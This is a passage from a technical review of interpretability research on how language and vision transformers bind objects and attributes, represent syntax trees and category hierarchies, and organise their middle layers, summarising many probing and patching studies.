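Tags also transferred between tasks. In texts about three people, where chance is 0.33, tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Tags from texts that list all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, and tags from descriptions of coloured shapes gave 0.71. Tags from short biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tried, and it worked more reliably in larger ones. On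 one question-answering task, they found that the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

A tag contains no information about the object it marks. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that probes and sparse autoencoders could therefore miss it, since they look for meaningful features. They also consider that the tags could be effectively random from one text to the next. This seems unlikely for short texts, because the averaging would have cancelled out random tags along with the countries.

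### Order, names and pointers

Two later studies, which *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises, connect the tags to order. Dai and colleagues (2024) found a small subspace that encodes the order of the entities and attributes in a text, and patching along it changed which attribute the model paired with an entity. Prakash and colleagues found similar order tags in Llama-3-70B when it read stories about what characters believe. In their account, the model answers a question by following a pointer back to the position that holds the answer.

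Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether order is enough in longer lists. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the vector at the last position of the second text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the run on the first. The answer then depends on what the vector contains:

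| Information in the vector | Value from the second text | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Order | second pair | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |

With 20 groups of objects, order determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there were objects from groups near the one that order would select, so the order signal was still present but imprecise. The name and the pointer gave more precise signals, which partly compensated.

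The name works well for answering "What does Tim love?", because the vector at "tea" can contain a copy of "Tim". It can't work for "Who loves tea?", because the model computes the vector at "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so that vector can't contain a copy of "tea". For such questions, the model has to use "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it. To check that this is a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the first text. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer.

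They combined the three signals in a formula that gives a score to group i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u[i = l] + v[i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that order, name and pointer select. The first term is a bell curve centered on p, and it is wider when p is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights u and v depend on the group. When fitted to Gemma-2-2B's answers, the formula scored 0.95, where 1 means its probabilities are identical to the model's. Using order alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

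That last comparison understates how well order works, because it assumes that order picks out exactly one group. With the bell curve, order alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which member of the group the question asked for. The three signals together still did clearly better. The same general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Adding filler sentences between the groups made the name less influential and blurred the order signal, which might help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

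Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers an explanation for the blur. He studied the vector h at the last position of a question about a list of facts, and proposed that in the later middle layers

h ≈ c + aₚ

where c depends on the text and aₚ is an "address" for the p-th fact, which is the same in all texts. Subtracting the vector for a question about the first fact from the vector for a question about the second gives a₂ − a₁. Zhou averaged this difference over many texts and added it to a question about the first fact of a new list. If Petra eats buckwheat and Freya eats amaranth, the model should now say that Petra eats amaranth.

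In lists of four facts, such changes produced the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same length almost never did. When Zhou instead inserted the vector the model computes for the other question, all three models gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time. A shared address therefore describes Qwen well but leaves much of Llama's behaviour unexplained.

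Each address marks a fact's position in the list of facts, not a person's position in the list of names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the vector for a question about Carol was closer to the address of the second fact than to that of the third. In lists of up to eight facts, the later addresses lie closer together. If random noise of size σ disturbs the vector, the chance of confusing two addresses at distance d depends on d/2σ, so addresses that are closer together should be confused more often. The distance from an address to its nearest neighbour did predict how well the change worked (R² = 0.82 within models).

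This account also requires attention to compare the tags. A head's attention score is the product q·k of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) isolate the part of this product that depends on one property. They average the matrix qkᵀ over query-key pairs that match in that property, then subtract the average over pairs that don't. The main directions of the difference show which parts of the query and key vectors the head compares. In a small attention head trained on two known properties, they swapped the parts of two keys that encode both properties, and all the attention moved from one position to the other. They also used the method to find subspaces for binding in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

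### Tags with roles

A shared tag can show that Alice and Bob belong to the same fact, but it doesn't show which of them loves the other. Feng and Steinhardt avoided this problem because people and countries can't change places. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each entity has several relations. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city then has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation:

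| | 1: comes from | 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a linear fit recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the cities' vectors, using only a few directions. Plotted along the two main directions, the vectors formed a grid. The researchers then moved the vector for a city such as Berlin to different points on this plane and asked the model an analogy question: as Sean is to Perm, Jose is to what? The score of "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in its own cell and fell gradually as the vector moved away. Changing the relation number in the vector for the example answer, "Perm", shifted the model's preference to the city in another column. Changing the vectors along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

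Zhou found something similar for facts such as "Alice loves Bob". A question's vector depended on which fact it was about and on whether it asked who loves or who is loved. These two factors explained 65–82% of the variance between questions about the same text. A second number of this kind would be enough to distinguish Obama as the photographer from Obama as the person photographed, though nobody in these studies tested that sentence.

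### Linear relations between objects

If one object's vector already determines another's, the network doesn't need a tag to connect them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe an older idea of this kind, in which a relation holds between two objects when

tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b

with a matrix A and a vector b that depend only on the relation. For the relation between countries and capitals, the same A and b would have to take France to Paris and Thailand to Bangkok.

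*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether such a formula can reproduce a model's answers. The formula takes the subject's vector and predicts the vector that the model decodes into its answer. It beat random guessing on every relation and followed the model's behaviour on most of them. Leaving out either A or b made it much worse.

The linear method failed on some relations, such as the one between companies and their chief executives. GPT-J names the right chief executive for 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The model evidently uses a non-linear computation for these facts.

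The formula also applies only to knowledge stored in the weights, because no fixed A and b can map "Alice" to "France" in one text and to "Thailand" in the next. A later vector could contain a transformed copy of an earlier one, so that "France" determines "Alice", but only if attention first put the copy there. The composite would then be in a single vector, which is matrix binding again.

### Patches of the same object

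A vision transformer has a similar problem with single objects, because an object such as a dog can cover dozens of patches. Each patch can usually attend to every other patch, so no patch is the natural place to combine information about the dog, as the last token is for a name. The network could still combine that information at one patch, or it could leave it spread across the patches and mark them as belonging together.

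*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found a signal in these models for whether two patches belong to the same object. The signal occupies a small subspace, separate from the object's features, and influences where patches attend. Removing it made the models worse at later tasks and at their training objective, so they evidently use it.

The signal depends on the training method, so the transformer architecture alone is not enough to produce it. It appeared reliably in models trained with labelled images, in CLIP, and in DINO, which learns without labels by matching different views of an image. It was much weaker in MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches.

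*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) shows that the signal's high overall accuracy is misleading. The probability that a probe links two patches of the same object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. This range does not grow with the object, so the signal is weaker on large objects. A smaller part of the signal depends on the type of object rather than on distance, so the probe is more likely to link patches from two separate dogs than patches from a dog and a chair.

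A proper identifier should instead link the two ends of one large dog and separate two dogs that look alike, as Feng and Steinhardt's tags separate two people. The image models seem to have something closer to a mixture of nearness and similarity. The 2026 study is correlational, and its proposed next step is to intervene on position.

Less is known about how image models combine objects into scenes. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) proposes a perceptual stage, which extracts each object's features, followed by a relational stage, which compares the objects. One untested conjecture about the perceptual stage is that some early heads collect features from the patches around a central patch, and a later head merges them at the central patch. This conjecture is based on the observation that early heads attend mostly to nearby patches and later heads attend more widely, but that pattern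 is also compatible with many other mechanisms.

### Comparing the two kinds of account

Whether a composite is in one vector or spread over several positions makes a difference in experiments:

| | Composite in one vector | Objects at their own positions |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Replacing the vector changes the whole composite; the original positions no longer matter | Changing a tag gives an object a new partner and leaves the object itself intact |
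| More objects | Each one adds noise to the same vector | Each object keeps its own vector, but the tags become harder to tell apart |
| Typical errors | Confusion between objects with similar vectors | An object from a neighbouring pair |

On texts with separate facts, the results mostly support the second column. Swapping tags changes the pairings, and when models make errors in long lists, they confuse nearby groups. But the objects' vectors are not completely separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the vector for the last object in a group also contains information about the others, which makes it a small composite.

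In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested both possibilities on the same texts. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes to read every character's trait from each later description. Accuracy was 29.7% with one set of probe directions for all cases, 47.0% with two sets, and 56.3% with four. One set specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, so a single vector contains information about two characters, in separate directions.

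This resembles the matrix binding in which each position adds a transformed copy of the one before. If the transformation were a plain rotation, any two traits would be equally similar in both sets of directions, but the correlation between the two patterns of similarity was only 0.34.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested which information the model uses by patching its activations on short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Changing the information about Alice at Bob's position affected the answer when the question was who came after Alice, but had virtually no effect when the question was whether anyone is tall or what the tall character is called. Only changes at Alice's own position affected those answers. The model had two copies of Alice's trait but used the original for ordinary questions.

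They then wrote sentences that require one position to hold two pairings: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger models also often made errors. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's position can hold one pairing. The difficulty therefore seems to come from storing two pairings at "food" rather than from the number of facts.

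Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on the hard sentences. They may have learned to hold two pairings in one vector, or to store the second pairing at the full stop. The researchers could measure only these models' answers, so they can't tell which. All the models had to answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning first can avoid the problem by restating the facts in separate sentences.

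### Several formats at once

The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we have no reason to expect a network to use only one form of representation. A natural language has words that refer to things and sentences that can be true or false, and a transformer may also combine different forms. In his view, some content is in directions within a vector, and some is in the relations between vectors, which attention heads compute by comparing queries and keys.

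Mallory adds that a relation between two vectors represents a relation between two things only if some operation in the network uses it. In his example, a recurrent network compresses its input into one running vector and has no operation that compares the vectors of separate words. Attention compares these vectors, so it can use information that no single vector contains.

Bogdan and Lindsey's result shows why the condition matters. A probe can read Alice's trait at Bob's position, and that copy represents something for the model when the question is who came after Alice, but apparently not when the question is who is tall. Mallory's argument is consistent with this difference but doesn't predict it, so researchers have to find out for each task which vectors and relations the network uses.

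## How nested parts and categories are represented

Objects and composites nest in two easily confused ways, as parts of a whole and as kinds within a category. "Tower" is part of the phrase "the Eiffel Tower", which can be part of a sentence. A poodle is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal. Linguists draw both hierarchies as trees, but a network needs different operations to represent them. A part-of tree requires binding each part to its place in the whole. Addition is enough for categories, because a kind has no place that needs binding. Whatever is true of all dogs is true of poodles, so the vector for "poodle" can contain the vector for "dog" plus something extra.

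Probes recover part-of trees from transformers trained on artificial languages, though hardly anyone has tested whether the networks use these trees. Categories are also clearly detectable in the vectors of language models, but the best-known claim about their geometry faces a serious objection.

### Syntax trees

A common way to draw the syntax of a sentence is to link each word to the word it depends on. In "Obama photographed the tower", both "Obama" and "tower" depend on "photographed", and "the" depends on "tower". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "Obama" is two links from "tower" and three from "the".

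In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed a way to look for such trees in a network's vectors, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. Their probe is a matrix B, trained so that for any two words i and j in a sentence

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors.

Squared distance suits a tree because it can equal the number of links between two words. Suppose each link has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the unit vectors on the path from the root to that word. Then "Obama" is e₁, "tower" is e₂ and "the" is e₂ + e₃. Subtracting one word's vector from another cancels any links they share and leaves only those on the path between them. For "Obama" and "the", this gives e₁ − e₂ − e₃, whose squared length is 3, the number of links between them.

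A probe like this learns from trees drawn by linguists, and for natural text nobody can check which tree is "true". Much of the later work therefore uses artificial languages, where researchers generate every sentence from a known tree.

### Grammars with known trees

These languages come from context-free grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing one symbol with several, such as "sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase". A program starts with a top symbol and applies rules until only tokens remain, and the record of these replacements is the tree. The model receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the symbols above them. If each rule also has a probability, every missing token has a best possible prediction, which researchers can compare with the model's prediction.

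The classical way to compute that prediction is the inside-outside algorithm. The inside pass works upwards. For every symbol z and every stretch of tokens from i to j, it computes the probability that z produces exactly those tokens. If each rule replaces one symbol with two, this is

inside(z, i, j) = Σ P(z → a b) · inside(a, i, k) · inside(b, k+1, j)

summed over all rules for z and all points k where the stretch could divide. The outside pass works downwards. For each stretch, it computes the probability of all the surrounding tokens together with z in that place. Multiplying the two results and dividing by the probability of the whole text gives the probability that z really did produce the stretch.

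The outside pass matters because a stretch of words can look like a unit without being one. In "I know Obama photographed the tower", the first three words could be a complete sentence on their own, and only the rest of the text shows that they aren't a unit here.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, showed that the inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions of masked words in text from such a grammar. By probing models that had learned to fill in masked words in such text, they recovered approximate parse trees and the algorithm's probabilities for individual stretches of text. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports a similar finding for models that predict the next token. Linear probes could read the hidden symbols above each token, and the boundaries of the stretches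 those symbols cover, from the vectors in the last layer.

In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) studied how the tree develops across layers. They trained standard language models on artificial grammars until the models' predictions closely matched the true probabilities. Using probes, they found information that classical parsing algorithms use, and it appeared in a consistent order. Early layers accumulated local patterns, and later layers combined these into a compact summary of the wider context. They call this a local-to-global mechanism.

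The three researchers also built a transformer by hand that parses grammars with two-symbol rules. The number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, as one would expect if units merge in pairs. Merging 8 tokens this way takes three rounds, and merging 1,024 takes ten. The trained models' predictions and internal vectors closely resembled those of the hand-built one.

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) points out that these experiments used a single tree shape. If every sentence has the same shape, a model can learn once which positions belong together instead of working it out for each sentence. English sentences vary in shape, so Parley used a grammar whose sentences do too.

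The grammar has three levels of rules and eight possible symbols at each level. Each symbol splits into two or three symbols at the next level, so sentences are 8 to 27 tokens long and there are 1,872 possible tree shapes. The model had to predict the last token of a sentence from all the tokens before it. Parley tested it only on sentences in which every symbol had split into three. These sentences made up about one in 8,000 training examples, and about 10¹⁶ different ones are possible, so the model could not have done well by memorising them.

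What makes the task hard is local ambiguity. The last three tokens, a b c, may be a genuine triple. But b c may also be a genuine pair that happens to follow an a from another part of the tree. The model's loss fell in distinct steps, and Parley calculated the value expected at each. With v symbols per level and a fraction f of all possible pairs and triples allowed by the grammar, a model that looks only at the last three tokens and can't distinguish the two cases should have a loss of

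ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

A model that can distinguish them should reach ln(vf). Each further level of rules lowers the loss again. For v = 8 and f = 1/4, Parley's formulas translate into these numbers of equally likely candidates for the last token:

| Information the model uses | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Last three tokens, pairs and triples confused | 3.4 |
| Last three tokens, known to be a triple | 2.0 |
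| Rules of the lowest two levels | 1.4 |
| Rules of all three levels | 1.3 |

At each step, a linear probe became able to read the hidden symbol that the step requires. The probe read it at the last token of the stretch the symbol covers, which is also where names and split words form. In networks of 6 and 12 layers, the probe for the highest of these symbols reached its full accuracy around the middle layer and kept it in later layers. A probe trained at the final position to predict the missing token kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as an inside pass and the second half as an outside pass.

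When Parley trained a three-layer network on a single tree shape, this division disappeared. After each layer, the network's prediction was as good as the rules up to that level allow, which agrees with the local-to-global order that Zhou, Wang and Yang found. On varied shapes, Parley could not get a three-layer network to reach the best possible loss, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps. Six layers were enough, and twelve were barely better. In this setting, the network seems to need a second half because of ambiguity, since it has to assemble possible phrases before the wider context can rule any of them out.

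The interpretation as an outside pass is the less well supported part of this result, because any network that refines its prediction in late layers would show gradual improvement at the final position, whatever it computes along the way. All the evidence comes from probes. A direct test would be to replace the vector that encodes a high-level symbol with one for a different symbol and check whether the predicted token changes as the grammar requires.

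### An argument that transformers can't use trees

Colin Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers lack the right format for syntax. He sorts formats into three families. Sublinear formats, such as sets, have no order. Linear formats, such as lists, put their elements in a single order. Supralinear formats, such as trees and graphs, have more structure than a single order. Cognitive science indicates that people need supralinear formats for language, but Klein argues from the way transformers process the residual stream that they support linear formats at best.

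The probing results don't refute this, because Klein distinguishes the format of a representation from its content. In his view, the format consists of the operations one can perform on the representation and what those operations preserve. A photograph of a graph contains all the information in the graph, but nobody can add a node to the photograph and have the connections update. Klein accepts that transformers must represent facts about linguistic structure in some way, and a probe that reads a tree from a model's vectors may have found only those facts.

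Klein also accepts that simple formats can be combined into more complex ones, as when a programmer builds a graph out of ordinary lookup tables. This weakens his case, because the transformer architecture can support something that works like a tree, at least up to a certain depth. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that parse grammars of a fixed depth from the bottom up, combining phrases into larger phrases, and specifies what the attention heads and feed-forward layers do. Klein illustrates his point with a programming textbook's definition of a pair as anything that lets two objects be joined and then recovered. The recursive matrix binding described earlier approximately meets this definition, which also weakens his case.

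His claim is easier to defend for trees of unlimited depth. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) note that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, ordinary transformers can't recognise all context-free languages, or even all regular languages, the simpler class that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. But people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so a limit on depth doesn't by itself distinguish transformers from human readers.

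As an alternative, Klein suggests that transformers learn shortcuts that imitate a machine with a fixed number of states. The grammar experiments don't strictly rule this out, because Parley's grammar has only three levels and so produces a finite number of sentences, and a machine with enough states can handle any finite language. The number of states could be enormous, though, and Klein's theory gives no particular reason to expect a separate symbol to become readable at the end of each phrase. Klein published the paper as an unfinished draft and was not fully satisfied with it, but he stood by its general argument. The experiments so far suggest that the architecture permits trees of limited depth and that trained networks contain the information such trees would hold, but nobody has yet shown that the networks operate on that information as a tree.

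### Parts of objects in images

Researchers have studied image models with artificial scenes for the same reason that they have studied language models with artificial grammars. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, replaced natural images with boards of 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 cells, with one of about twenty symbols in each cell. Ten background symbols fill the empty areas, and another ten make up the objects. An object is a fixed arrangement of symbols on a small grid, much as two eyes, a nose and a mouth make up a face. The same symbol can occur in several objects. Larger composites consist of several objects in a fixed arrangement.

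The researchers hid some of the symbols and trained a three-layer transformer to restore them. It received no information about which symbols belong to which object, but it could still restore boards it had never seen. To do this, it had to infer the object from a few visible parts and then infer the missing parts.

The vectors of tokens with related meanings, such as those that belong to the same object, temporarily became similar. While they are similar, later layers can apply the same computation to every part of an object. The vectors must become distinct again before the output, because the network has to produce a different symbol at each position. Ferry and colleagues also manipulated these shared representations and concluded from the effects that the network relies on them to determine what to restore. This is stronger evidence than the grammar studies provide, because those studies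 only used probes.

The evidence for nested parts is weaker. The researchers report that representations of composite objects reflect the objects they contain, but they describe this evidence as qualitative.

They then added a second network that encoded the first network's final vectors as a short string of code words. The first network had to restore the scene from this string alone, with every cell of the board hidden. The code words came to match features of the scenes almost one to one, and the researchers could steer the restored scene by changing them. This is better evidence than a probe trained on chosen labels, because the researchers didn't specify which features the code words should represent. But the training rewarded short descriptions from which a scene could be rebuilt, and a list of the scene's objects is such a description. The code words may therefore reflect the training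 objective more than how the original network organised its vectors.

It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to real images. The objects here have fixed parts in fixed places, and the researchers simplified the problem further by keeping position information in a separate matrix. In MAE, the large image model with the most similar training task, the signal linking patches of the same object was much weaker than in other models.

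### Items, relations and analogies by depth

If a network builds larger structures out of smaller ones, the larger ones should appear in deeper layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested this on ordinary language models with three kinds of short text. The first kind named a single item, such as "An apple", and Bogdan used classifiers to predict from each layer's vectors whether the item is edible or has other common properties. The second kind involved a relation between two items. One test was whether a classifier could predict if the animal would eat the food in phrases such as "A leaf and a deer". The third kind involved relations between relations, in analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

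The tests were designed to prevent shortcuts. In the food test, the classifiers were trained on plant-eaters and tested on meat-eaters, or the reverse, so they could not simply learn that meat is food. The harder invalid analogies only switched the last two items, as in "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both halves still contain a sensible pair, so detecting the mistake requires comparing them.

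In Llama-3.2-3b, which has 28 layers, the results followed the expected order:

| Structure | Layers where it was easiest to read |
|---|---|
| Properties of one item | 2–7 |
| Relation between two items | 8–12 |
| Analogy between two relations | 10–15 |

The step from relations to analogies was much smaller than the step from items to relations. Properties of single items became harder to read after their peak, then slightly easier again in the last layers. Bogdan suggests that the model returns to less abstract information there to predict the next word.

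However, the layer at which a classifier succeeds reflects distance in the text as well as the level of structure. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the short text and applied the classifiers to the last word of the filler, the classifiers could still detect the items and relations from the beginning, but in deeper layers than before. The information was no more abstract and had only come from further back. A deep layer can therefore contain a simple fact about two things mentioned much earlier.

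The results for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b are harder to reconcile with a single rising hierarchy. Relations and analogies were easiest to read in layers 12–16 and 25–33, with a clear dip in between. In the dip, information from before the filler became easier to read, which Bogdan considers consistent with a temporary shift towards wider context. The information in attention outputs also alternated between neighbouring layers. The smaller model showed neither the dip nor the alternation.

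The large model's later peak lies at 31–41% of the network's depth, close to the 29–43% for relations in the small model. The earlier peak, at 15–20%, was unexpected. Bogdan raises the possibility that large models run several hierarchies in parallel. Alternatively, the earlier peak may reflect familiar associations, since "church" and "organ" often occur together and a model could register this without representing the relation between them. But the analogies with switched items also showed both peaks, and association alone doesn't explain those well.

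All of this evidence comes from small sets of texts, with 60 word pairs in one test and 50 analogies in another, and depends on how well classifiers can read each layer. A dip in accuracy might mean that the information has changed into a form that a linear classifier can no longer read. Testing that would require removing the information at the first peak and checking whether the second peak disappears.

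### The geometry of categories

The most influential proposal for how models represent categories comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the requirement that adding the "animal" vector to a model's final vector should make words for animals more likely but leave the odds of "dog" against "eagle" unchanged. If those odds changed, the vector would represent some mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

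The requirement has exact consequences. Let g(y) be the output vector for the token y, after a rescaling described below, and let v(w) be the vector for the category w. Then v(w) · g(y) must have the same value for every token in the category, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, it is 0 for all other tokens. Park and colleagues set the length of v(w) so that the shared value equals ‖v(w)‖², and prove that for any category z inside w

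v(w) · (v(z) − v(w)) = 0

For two categories z₁ and z₂ inside w, they also prove that

v(w) · (v(z₁) − v(z₂)) = 0

In these formulas, the "mammal" vector is the whole "animal" vector plus a step at right angles to it, so the two vectors are not themselves at right angles. For example, "animal" could be (1,0,0), "mammal" (1,1,0), "bird" (1,−1,0) and "dog" (1,1,1). Each move down the hierarchy adds a step in a new direction. The difference between "bird" and "mammal" is (0,−2,0), which has no component along "animal", so moving from mammals to birds doesn't make a word more or less of an animal.

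Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, and kept those with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. According to the theory, the product v(w) · g(y), divided by ‖v(w)‖², should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for others. For the nouns, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens. Llama-3-8B gave largely similar results.

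The trouble lies in the rescaling, known as whitening. If u is a token's original output vector, ū the average over the vocabulary and C the covariance matrix, then

g = C^(−1/2) (u − ū)

Park and colleagues chose whitening to make concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to, orthogonal. But whitening pushes all the token vectors towards right angles with one another, whatever the tokens mean.

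Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, show what follows from this with six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors a, b, c, d, e and f exactly orthogonal. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains the first three tokens, and a subcategory, "lant", that contains only the first. With the lengths that Park and colleagues' definition requires, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. Since each token vector has length 1,

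v(blegg) · v(lant) = 1/3 and ‖v(blegg)‖² = 3/9 = 1/3

so the first formula holds exactly for a category that means nothing. (Golechha and colleagues leave out the division by 3, but the formula needs it.)

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair of vectors orthogonal. But random directions are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Similarities would have to be clearly closer to zero than that to be evidence of a special geometry. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on categories filled with random objects and found much the same orthogonality. They also found it for joy and sadness, which as opposites should point in opposite directions, and even for output vectors from an untrained matrix.

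The objection means that orthogonality is not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy, but it is weaker against the test on held-out words. A random collection of words gives no basis for predicting which other words belong to it, and the real categories passed this test while the shuffled ones failed. The output vectors therefore contain information about categories that a linear method can find, but it is still an open question whether they arrange "poodle", "dog" and "animal" in a particular way.

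*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different account, based on how often words appear near each other in text, that doesn't depend on exact right angles. It predicts that in simple word vectors built from these counts, the directions of greatest variation first separate large branches of the hierarchy, then progressively smaller ones. For example, one direction might separate animals from plants, and a later one birds from mammals. The study found this pattern in word2vec, an older method for producing word vectors, and in large language models. On this account, a model can acquire a hierarchy of kinds simply because words for similar things occur in similar contexts.

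Park and colleagues' method also can't represent anything that has no token of its own, because it uses only the output matrix. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, a baseball player whose name spans two words. The study proposes a way to look for hierarchies in the intermediate layers instead, where the vector for a whole name first becomes available.

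### Missing categories in sparse autoencoders

Hierarchies of kinds cause a failure in sparse autoencoders in which the entry for a general category is inactive for members of a subcategory. Suppose the network represents a dog by a vector D and a poodle by D + P, where D and P have length 1 and are at right angles. The natural dictionary has one entry for D and one for P. In a text about a poodle, both are active with a coefficient of 1, so the coefficients add up to 2. But the autoencoder could replace the second entry with (D + P)/√2, which represents the poodle by itself with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, but training penalises the sum of the coefficients, so it favours the second dictionary, in which the "dog" entry is inactive for poodles.

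The "dog" entry then activates on beagles and terriers but not on poodles. David Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed the general one. It is easy to overlook, since the text that activates the "dog" entry is all about dogs. A researcher who used that entry to detect dogs would miss poodles, and switching it off to remove dogs from the model's output would leave poodles in place. This problem with categories differs from the one with composites, which can give an autoencoder duplicate entries for the same object.

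Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent this. Training tries to reduce the reconstruction error of a small group of entries used alone, of a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the example, suppose the small group contains D. If D is inactive for a poodle, the group outputs nothing and its squared error is ‖D + P‖² = 2. If D is active, the squared error is ‖P‖² = 1. Keeping D inactive still reduces the total size of the coefficients by 2 − 1.41 = 0.59, but it now increases the error by 1. Training will therefore keep the "dog" entry active unless the penalty on coefficient size has about 1.7 times the weight of the error.

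The remedy works between groups, but two entries in the same group can still absorb each other, because no smaller group is trained to reconstruct the input with only one of them. The training scheme itself also favours general entries in the small groups, so a neat hierarchy in the dictionary is not evidence that the network stores "animal" separately from "dog".

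## What the middle layers hold

The vector at each position starts as the current token and ends as a prediction of the next. There is good evidence that the middle layers hold information beyond a gradually shifting blend of the two, such as the meaning of a word the model is translating or an intermediate step towards an answer. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change this information and the output changes to match. Measurements of the vectors' geometry and comparisons with the human brain are consistent with this but are much weaker evidence.

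### A peak in intrinsic dimension

The vectors a layer produces for many texts form a cloud of points in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the cloud may fill only a small part of that space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent values needed to describe the points in a small neighbourhood with little loss. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers are enough to specify any point on it.

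It can be estimated from distances alone. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. If rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour and r₂ₖ the distance to the 2k-th, then

(r₂ₖ / rₖ)^d ≈ 2, so d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

On a flat sheet the ratio is about 1.41, and in ten dimensions it is about 1.07. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used the GRIDE estimator, which fits d to the ratios μ of all the points at once. In the simplest case, k = 1, the ratios have the probability density d/μ^(d+1), and the best-fitting d is 1 divided by the average of ln μ. Cheng and colleagues looked for a range of k over which the estimate hardly changed, because very small neighbourhoods mostly reflect noise and very large ones reflect the curvature of the sheet.

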